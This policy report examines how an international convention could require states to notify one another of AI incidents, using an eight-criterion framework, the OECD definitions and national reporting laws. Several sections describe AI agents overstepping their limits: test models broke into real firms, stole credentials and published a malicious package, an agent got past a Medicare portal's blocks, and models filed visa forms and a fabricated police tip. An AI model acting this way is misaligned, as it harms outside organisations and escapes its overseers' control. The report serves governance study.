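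### Named events, numbers and judgement

A duty to report named events is the easiest to enforce, because the main question is whether the event happened. The health regulations use this method for smallpox and a few other diseases. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and its wording may still require judgement. If the list included "theft of the weights of a dangerous model", for example, a government would have to decide which models are dangerous. Drafters could reduce the need for judgement by using a fact about the model that others can check, such as how much computing power was used to train it.

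A numerical threshold leaves even less room for argument. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. But a warning is useless if it has to wait until the casualties or losses are counted. Thresholds work better when the reporting company can measure them itself. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption, which a bank can measure from its own systems. An AI developer could similarly count the outside computers that its model reached.

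A general test of significance covers accidents that nobody foresaw, but it leaves the decision to the government with the most to lose. Parts of the EU's AI Act use this kind of test. The Act covers "serious harm to a person's health" without defining "serious", and it also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues consider the second test impractical under time pressure.

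A sensible draft would probably list a few specific events and add a general clause for unforeseen ones. Other states could realistically enforce only the list, but the general clause would give a cooperative government a legal reason to report a new kind of incident.

### The eight-criterion framework of April 2026

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom belong to Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, developed a detailed test for when an AI incident needs an international response. They reduced 27 possible factors to eight criteria. An assessor applies these in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" (an international response is needed), "alert" (warn or help other countries), or "discard" (no international action).

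1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? The assessor also records how confident the answer is. A firm "no" ends the assessment, but a doubtful case stays in while someone investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national security uses. The framework, as written, excludes nothing.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of weights that would make serious misuse much easier, where nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's loss of any confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of them means "escalate", even before harm occurs.
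4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If another incident with the same root cause happened recently enough, the assessor adds up the harm and judges the incidents together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a shared pattern of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm occurred, and how severe is it? The assessor looks for harm in ten categories, from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms, and grades each on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any category means "escalate".
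6. Do countries need to cooperate to contain the harm? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means "escalate". So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action abroad. Otherwise cross-border spread leads to an "alert".
7. Has a contained incident left permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, the assessor escalates. The authors separate four stages of recovery: halting the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring it technically and repairing the effects on society.
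8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If both answers are yes, the result is "alert". Otherwise it is "discard".

The authors tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool from the US developer Anthropic, against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
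| The chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed, with about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border, irreversible harm |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Possible wider hazard |
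| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel reportedly used AI systems to select military targets | Discard | Military use |
| A user whose violent chats OpenAI's systems had flagged carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not among the causes |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Severity |
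| A linked Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity |

The framework worked best on severe, self-contained incidents in which investigators could trace what the AI system did. The test was small, though. The last two incidents overlap, and the same authors wrote and applied the criteria.

Two of the three decisions to discard a case conflict with the framework's own rules. Criterion 2 excludes no field, yet the authors discarded the Israeli case as military, although they rated it potentially the most severe of the ten. They suggest referring such cases elsewhere. States would probably insist on a military exclusion anyway, as they did for nuclear weapons in 1986. The ricin case should arguably have stayed open under criterion 1, since nobody knew whether the accused had used AI. The police held the evidence, as possibly did OpenAI, the developer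 of ChatGPT.

A more serious problem is that the upper levels of the severity scale mostly measure tangible losses, so it handles humiliation, emotional dependence and delusion badly. The paper puts the combined harm of the Grok images at level 3 in one place and at level 4 or 5 in another. The case escalated anyway because the harm had crossed borders, but a government accused of hiding an incident could easily defend a lower score.

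Patterns of incidents also caused difficulty, because the time windows can close before anyone connects the incidents. This happened with the Russian campaign, which investigators pieced together months or years later. Most of that campaign left no useful signal in any developer's systems.

Criterion 3 is the best candidate for a treaty trigger and would be the easiest part of the framework to enforce, because its three emergencies are close to being plain facts. It is also the least tested part, because none of the ten incidents led to escalation under it as they actually happened. The only case that did was an invented version of the ricin incident, in which an AI system was confirmed to have helped.

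### The OECD's definition of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a simpler definition. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment. It may also be disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly cause such harm is an AI hazard. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds the more severe categories of serious incident, disaster and serious hazard.

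The basic definition would be both too broad and too narrow as a treaty trigger. A copyright breach in one country could count as an incident, though no foreign government needs an urgent warning about it. The theft of a model's weights would probably count only as a hazard until someone used them to do harm. The definition also has no cross-border test, whereas the one from Gomez and colleagues centers on the need for other countries to act.

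The OECD wrote its definitions to give regulators a common vocabulary, and deliberately left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. That flexibility is useful for comparing statistics, but in a notification duty it would let each government choose what to report.

### Anthropic's test breaches, July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs for anything similar. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

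The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it kept going after recognising that the system was real.
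- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

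The framework predates the disclosure, but its questions are easy to apply. AI clearly caused the breaches, and no field is out of scope. Nobody received help with a weapon, and no weights left the company. Criterion 3 probably does not apply because Anthropic could still shut the models down, although for weeks the company didn't know there was anything to stop.

Under criterion 4, the three breaches share a technical cause, but Anthropic gave no exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether they happened within 30 days of one another. Grouping them with OpenAI's case is harder to justify because OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had an open connection. Under criterion 5, there was harm to property and probably to privacy, but the Moltbook exposure scored only 2 or 3, so level 4 seems unlikely.

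Criterion 6 could then decide the case, because harm that reached two countries would require escalation, however small the damage. Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries. If they were all in one country, criterion 7 would probably not apply, because it is doubtful that the loss matters abroad, even though the stolen data cannot meaningfully be recovered. Criterion 8 would depend on whether the breaches had nearly become severe. The result could therefore be "escalate", "alert" or "discard", depending on the organisations' unpublished locations and a guess about what might have happened.

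The answer is clearer under the OECD's definition. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classes the breaches as an incident because actual harm occurred. An AI system generated that label, and the monitor carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official view.

The possible triggers would have started the clock on very different dates:

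| Trigger | If the clock runs from the event | If it runs from the developer's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an outside organisation | April | 24 July |
| Unauthorised action outside the test environment | April | 23 July on suspicion, 24 July on confirmation |
| Near miss, meaning an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test | April at the latest | 23 July |
| Theft of weights | Never | Never |
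| Dangerous capability found in testing | Probably never, since the models used basic techniques | Probably never |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Never | Never |
| Judgement of significance | No fixed date | Whenever the home state decided |

On 23 July Anthropic began its review, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber tests. It identified all three incidents the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. A reporting duty that depended on a victim confirming harm could not have started before 27 July.

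At least 12 weeks passed between the first breach and its discovery. If the reporting clock started at the event, the United States, as home state, would have been violating the convention for most of that time without knowing it. Few governments would accept such a rule. Starting the clock at discovery is fairer but gives companies a reason not to look, and Anthropic looked only because a competitor had published. A convention could instead start the clock when the developer knew, or should have known from its own logs, and require every report to state when the incident happened. Disputes over what a developer should have known would be slow, but investigators could at least examine the logs.

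Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that it blames the test set-up more than the models' aims. That may be right, but if states had to report only "loss of control", a government could use the same explanation to argue that it had nothing to report. A requirement to report any case in which "a model gained access to an outsider's system without permission" would cover all three breaches, whatever their cause.

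### Too many reports or too few

A low threshold produces so many warnings that people stop reading them. It also lets a government hide a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. A high threshold makes each report more alarming, which gives governments another reason not to report. They might draw that lesson from South Africa, which faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant.

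Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the reporting workload. Six of the 141,006 runs led to the three breaches, or about one run in 23,500. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into an outside system would have produced three reports from that review, which any competent authority could handle. A duty to report every supposedly sealed test that had a working internet connection might have produced many more. However, these figures are one company's own count, and the numbers could change quickly as more capable models come into wider use.

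It is harder to decide when states must report continuous harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of risk such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues found that harm of this kind always meets their cross-border criterion, so a state would have to report it continually. They suggest borrowing from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Developers would first have to measure the harm in the same way as each other, which they don't yet do. An early notification convention could reasonably leave out continuous harms at the start.

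The framework's two levels of response could reduce the conflict. A state could send a brief, confidential notice for every event on a short list, and a full warning only when others need to act. False alarms would then take some staff time, while a missed theft of weights could not be remedied.

### Objections to publishing the triggers

One objection to a public list is that it shows hostile states and criminals what governments fear. Gomez and colleagues considered a similar risk, that their account of gaps in reporting rules could help someone exploit them. They judged it low because anyone can already find the gaps by reading the published laws. The same reasoning applies to broad categories such as theft of model weights, but it is weaker for precise technical limits, because a developer could learn from them exactly how far it can go before it must report.

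Drafters could put those limits in a confidential annex, but this would weaken enforcement. Journalists and laboratories exposed several of the accidents and outbreaks that governments played down, but they could not recognise a breach if the limits were secret. Neither could smaller states without access to the annex.

The reports may reveal more than the list does. If a government reports that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, every recipient learns what that model can do. The first notice could give only the type of event, its date and whether the danger continues, and technical details could follow in confidence. Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose far more, as Anthropic did on 30 July. A short notice would not reassure a government that wants to keep the capability itself secret, and such a government would probably stay silent under any wording.

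The stronger objection is that a developer that knows the triggers could evade them by skipping a dangerous test, keeping poor logs or dividing one incident into several small ones. A vague rule would make evasion easier, though, because the developer could argue that nothing reportable had happened. The home state can reduce evasion by requiring developers to run certain tests and keep logs for a fixed period. Missing records would then be a breach in themselves, which investigators could prove without knowing what the model had done.

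## Getting a report from a multinational developer to the right governments

Before one government can warn another about an AI incident, someone at the developer has to notice it, work out what happened and report it to the developer's home state. Officials there assess the report and notify the affected states, whose officials then have to read the notice and act on it. A delay at any step delays every later one.

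The best record of such a chain comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. No treaty applied, and OpenAI wrote to Australia directly rather than through the US government, but the notice still took almost 12 weeks to arrive.

### The Medicare breach by date

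OpenAI had set an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get unpublished data from Australia's health statistics institute and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and got around the site's blocks to reach files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the released documents from there:

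| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
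| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but the documents and the other accounts agree on June. The delay between the break-in and OpenAI's email is usually given as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

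OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company therefore took 43 to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to 40 to write to Australia. It's hard to see why it needed a month to send a short warning. The review covered billions of runs, so staff may have had many cases to sort through, but Anthropic notified the victims of its own test breaches three days after identifying them that July. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

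OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware gives this as the reason the Australian case was missing from the first six reports. The Slow Track may explain why the public heard nothing, but not why Services Australia had to wait, since a company can warn a victim privately long before it publishes anything.

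The Australian government was also slow to handle the report. OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", so the agency treated it as a low-impact software flaw. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week before the email. The two sides could therefore reach each other at a senior level, though it is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

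Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. Two days later, Albanese still thought it might have interacted with three other government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles then said those visits appeared normal and the incident's overall impact was relatively minor. Australia was lucky that the incident was not more serious, because the same delays would have applied to a serious breach.

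### Developers are slow to notice

Two further cases came out in October. In one, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

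In the other case, a Claude model came across a web page asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting near the scene. A spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

Anthropic reported both cases itself. Its record can be set beside the Australian case:

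| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 43–54 days | 29–40 days |
| Philadelphia murder tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | About four months for the May form, three to eight weeks for the rest | Under three weeks |
| Three test breaches disclosed in July (Anthropic) | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |

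In nearly every case, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to decide what to do about it. These cases include only incidents that companies eventually found, so the true average delay is probably longer. A convention whose deadlines begin at discovery would not shorten the time before discovery, which is the longer part of the delay.

No other country needed to be warned about the visa forms, because the home state was also the victim. If the model had found a French or Indian consulate's form instead, an AI convention would have required the United States to notify that country of an event that US officials did not learn about until October.

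### Which state should send the notice

Suppose a company headquartered in the United States runs a model in a Norwegian data centre, on machines rented from a French cloud provider, and the model breaks into a Brazilian hospital's computer systems. If an AI convention copied the nuclear convention's wording on jurisdiction or control, the United States, Norway and France might all have to notify Brazil, and each might assume that another had done so.

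The United States is the best placed of the three because it can order the developer's staff to explain what happened and hand over the logs. Norway can send an inspector into the building, but an inspector who doesn't know what ran on the machines will learn very little from them. France can demand billing and traffic records from the cloud provider, which would show that the developer's machines contacted the hospital but probably not why.

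A sensible draft would give the home state the main duty to notify. Any other party that learned of the incident would also have to notify unless it had confirmed that the home state had already done so. Brazil might then receive two notices about one break-in, which would take its officials a few extra minutes to handle.

However, a developer could move its parent company's registration to a country outside the convention and keep its engineers where they are. Drafters could guard against this by defining the home state more broadly than usual, to include any state where people who can stop the model are based. The home state also needs power over contractors, such as the company that supplied Anthropic's test environments, because they may hold the only complete logs.

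Open-weight models make this much harder, because anyone can download and run them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that once the weights are published, developers can see far less of how people use or misuse the model. If someone in Turkey runs a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Singapore and it attacks a Canadian bank, neither the developer nor the Chinese government will have any record of it. The duty to notify should then fall on the state where the operator is, or on the one that hosts the server, if either can find out in time, though in practice Canada would usually know first.

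The developer's home state could still have a narrower duty to warn. If the developer learns that people can easily strip out a published model's safeguards, or that the model attacks other systems unprompted, its government could warn every party at once, since nobody knows who is running copies. A warning may be the only possible response because the developer can't recall the weights.

### When a state answers for a private developer

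A state is not normally responsible in international law for what a private company does. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies such rules, set out the exceptions in 2001. A state is responsible for a company's conduct if the company was exercising governmental powers granted by law, if it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

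Courts apply the test of control strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A developer that sells models to the government is much further from state control than the Contras were. The fact that OpenAI is an American company therefore did not by itself make the United States legally responsible for OpenAI's agent.

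A state can also be held responsible for failing to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop people under its authority from seriously harming other states. A state that takes no such steps has broken its own obligation, so nobody needs to attribute the company's act to it. In the classic case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn anyone, although Britain had not proved who laid the mines.

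This duty is hard to apply to AI because it depends on what a state knows. The court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from its close watch over the coast, and no government watches a developer's servers that closely. States also disagree on whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations expert group endorsed a version of it in 2015 as a voluntary norm, and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice had not yet made it a specific legal rule. The commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm require a state to warn its neighbours of an emergency "without delay", but they concern physical consequences such as floods and pollution and are unlikely to cover a stolen database.

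A convention can avoid much of this argument by making notification the state's own duty. That duty should cover incidents that the competent authority knew about or would have known about with reasonable supervision. Without the second part, a government could comply by making sure nobody told it about incidents.

The convention should also require each home state to pass a law obliging developers to report to the competent authority, and to give that authority enough staff and legal power to check compliance. Other parties could confirm that the law exists by reading the statute book, before any incident happened. If a company lied to a government that had a proper law and had enforced it, the government would have a fair defence.

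### Reporting laws in force or adopted

Several jurisdictions already require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to report safety incidents to the state (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union supplements its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice, which sets firm deadlines for companies that sign it. China has no single law for frontier models, and its nearest equivalent is a set of rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025.

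| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possible, with regulators bound by a confidentiality arrangement |
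| EU code of practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | As under the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Absent from the list of those with whom the state may share reports |
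| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No foreign recipient named |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Incidents above set levels of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | No route; other rules restrict sending unpublished software flaws abroad |

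China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they were written for companies whose own networks fail or come under attack. They probably don't cover a Chinese model that breaks into somebody else's system. It is also unclear which office would handle an AI report for other countries. Lee and Hedlin describe supervision split between the Cyberspace Administration and several ministries, while many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. A convention that required China to name one competent authority would force it to decide which office is responsible.

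The EU is the only one of the four with an explicit way to share reports abroad. Its rules also apply to any company that offers a model on the European market, so an American developer may have to send the EU a report that it doesn't have to send the US government.

None of these laws clearly applied to the Medicare breach. Nobody died, the agent did not deceive OpenAI in the way that SB 53 describes, and officials in Canberra rated the impact as low. The European five-day deadline is the closest fit, but the breach was hardly "serious", and a report to the AI Office would not have reached Canberra by itself. The deadlines are still useful as a test of timing. If each had started on 12 August and required notice to Australia, the email would have arrived as follows:

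| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (SB 53, emergencies) | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU code) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (SB 53, ordinary cases) | 27 August | 14 |

The strictest deadline in the table would still have left Australia uninformed for 55 days. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, whereas earlier discovery could have saved more than 40. If OpenAI had been required to check the logs of every internet-connected agent within a week, and to report within 72 hours of finding a break-in, Australia would have heard by 29 June. Automated checks on billions of runs would miss some cases, but this one should have been fairly easy to spot because the portal had repeatedly rejected the agent's requests.

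### The federal position in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, but according to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't set a deadline for reporting them or require the companies to tell a regulator.

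On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on Thursday 8 October and gave the Force details of its recent incidents the next day. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the Force responded by publicly demanding that AI companies notify those affected and address the harm. It said that disclosure had to be immediate and that the process was "not optional".

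TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, noted that the demand named no penalty and no means of enforcement. The Force is not a regulator. A developer that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration, and that may be enough to get developers to report for now. But a convention needs a reporting duty that still applies after a president loses interest in the issue.

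At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said on 17 October that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations.

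Three agencies published voluntary practices the day after that meeting: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Their main definition, as Hoefer explains it, is of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows instructions hidden by an attacker.

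That trigger suits this purpose better than those in most of the state laws. The Medicare breach would probably meet it, and Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much like such an incident, though the word "significant" is open to some argument. The practices also include companies keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agent did and finding the root cause, and they set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. All of this is voluntary, and a foreign government would hear of a report only if one of the agencies chose to pass it on.

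By November the administration was offering incentives. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes an attempt to get AI companies to report incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies hit by such attacks, which would give developers no incentive to report incidents involving their own models.

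The Force met AI companies again in early December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 to judge compliance with the accord. Auditors might find incidents that a company had missed, but the promises don't require them to tell the government.

Several bills in Congress would legally require developers to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would also require them to submit to independent audits. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though Lee and Hedlin describe it as stalled. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce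 Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A convention would need a similar deadline for passing reports to other countries.

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a listed category (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Other countries would then have one American office to deal with, but they would be worse off if the federal duty turned out weaker than New York's.

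Commerce would need more people for any of this. Its AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Lee and Hedlin put the budget at $15 million, which is still small for an office that might have to decide within hours whether to warn dozens of governments.

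### Direct notice or a single route

A convention could require the developer to report only to its home state, which would then notify the other parties. The developer would have one deadline and one form. Officials could remove details that might help an attacker, add intelligence that the developer lacks and send the report through a secure channel to people who are expecting it. The arrangement also fits how treaties work, since it gives the other parties a government to hold responsible.

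A single route through the developer's home state lets one government stop the warning. Russia never acknowledged the source of the 2017 ruthenium cloud, and under a single route no Russian company could properly have told neighbouring countries itself. An American administration that had just promised the public that AI was under control might also hesitate to pass on a report. Even an honest home state takes time to assess a report, and the affected state would not know about it in the meantime.

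Alternatively, each developer could notify every affected state itself. OpenAI did roughly this in Australia, and it bypasses a reluctant home government. National law is also moving in this direction. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach in November, and the third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The review itself creates no duty to report (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), but a law could follow in 2027.

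European data protection law gives some idea of the burden. A company with its main establishment in the EU can report a cross-border data breach to one lead authority, but a company with no establishment there may have to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live. For a large breach, that can mean more than two dozen notices within 72 hours, and a worldwide AI incident could require several times as many. The developer may not know where all the victims are. A small country can also do little to a foreign company with no office or assets on its territory. Some home states would object to a company sending security details abroad, and China's restrictions on sharing software flaws might make doing so illegal.

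The two routes can work together if the direct notice is very short. The developer would notify its home state and, at the same time, the contact point of every state where it knows a system is affected. The direct notice would name the affected system and leave the technical details to a full report, which the home state would send later. The home state would also warn any country the developer had missed. Each affected government would know to expect the full report and could ask for it if it didn't arrive.

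This would require the parties to promise not to punish a company for sending the short notice. China would probably refuse, and the defence and intelligence officials shaping the American process might too. A weaker draft could keep the single route but give the home state 24 hours to forward a short notice, whether or not it had finished its assessment. Each notice would have to state when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the home state received the report, so that the affected state could see who caused any delay.

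Neither route helps if the notice goes to an inbox that someone checks only once a day. Permanent contact points like the nuclear convention's would solve this cheaply, if the people on duty can recognise an AI incident even when the sender describes it as a vulnerability.

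## Detecting incidents that were not reported

Deadlines and contact points help only if a developer or government decides to report an incident. If one stays silent, other states have to find out another way. Detection is where an AI convention differs most from the nuclear one. Radioactive fallout crosses borders, and anyone with an air filter and a detector can measure it, as European laboratories did with ruthenium-106 in 2017. An AI incident may leave traces only in the developer's logs (the automatic records of what its computers did), which the developer can keep private or delete.

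The detection probability is the chance that other parties learn of an unreported incident. It depends on who besides the developer has evidence. It is probably highest when a model attacks a well-defended company. It is lowest when everything happens on the developer's own machines and only a few employees know.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Verification is a dominant theme in their proposals for treaties and institutions, but many of the writers are doubtful about it because software is intangible and changes quickly, private companies do most of the development, and outsiders struggle to monitor it. States also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

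Other authors are more hopeful because AI needs a lot of physical equipment. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the AI supply chain is easier to watch than the nuclear one. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Mauricio Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, similarly concludes that checks on chips could make verification about as manageable as it has been in nuclear arms control.

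These arguments are about who is building powerful models, and they don't help much with detecting incidents. A satellite can find a data centre, as it can a reactor, but the building looks the same from above whether or not a model inside it has just broken into a hospital's network.

Many AI incidents have an outside victim who can reveal them even if the developer doesn't report them. A model that enters someone else's computer usually leaves traces there, and the developer cannot easily delete all of them. The victim can then alert others, as a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant did in 1986, before the Soviet Union had disclosed the Chernobyl accident. This kind of detection doesn't work for stolen model weights, dangerous test results or a model that escapes its controls inside the company. It also fails when a model gives someone expert help with a weapon, because the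 people harmed can't tell where the attacker learned the method.

Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. She argues that the two fields need not be very similar, because finding out that a nuclear method will not work for AI is itself useful.

### The Hugging Face attack

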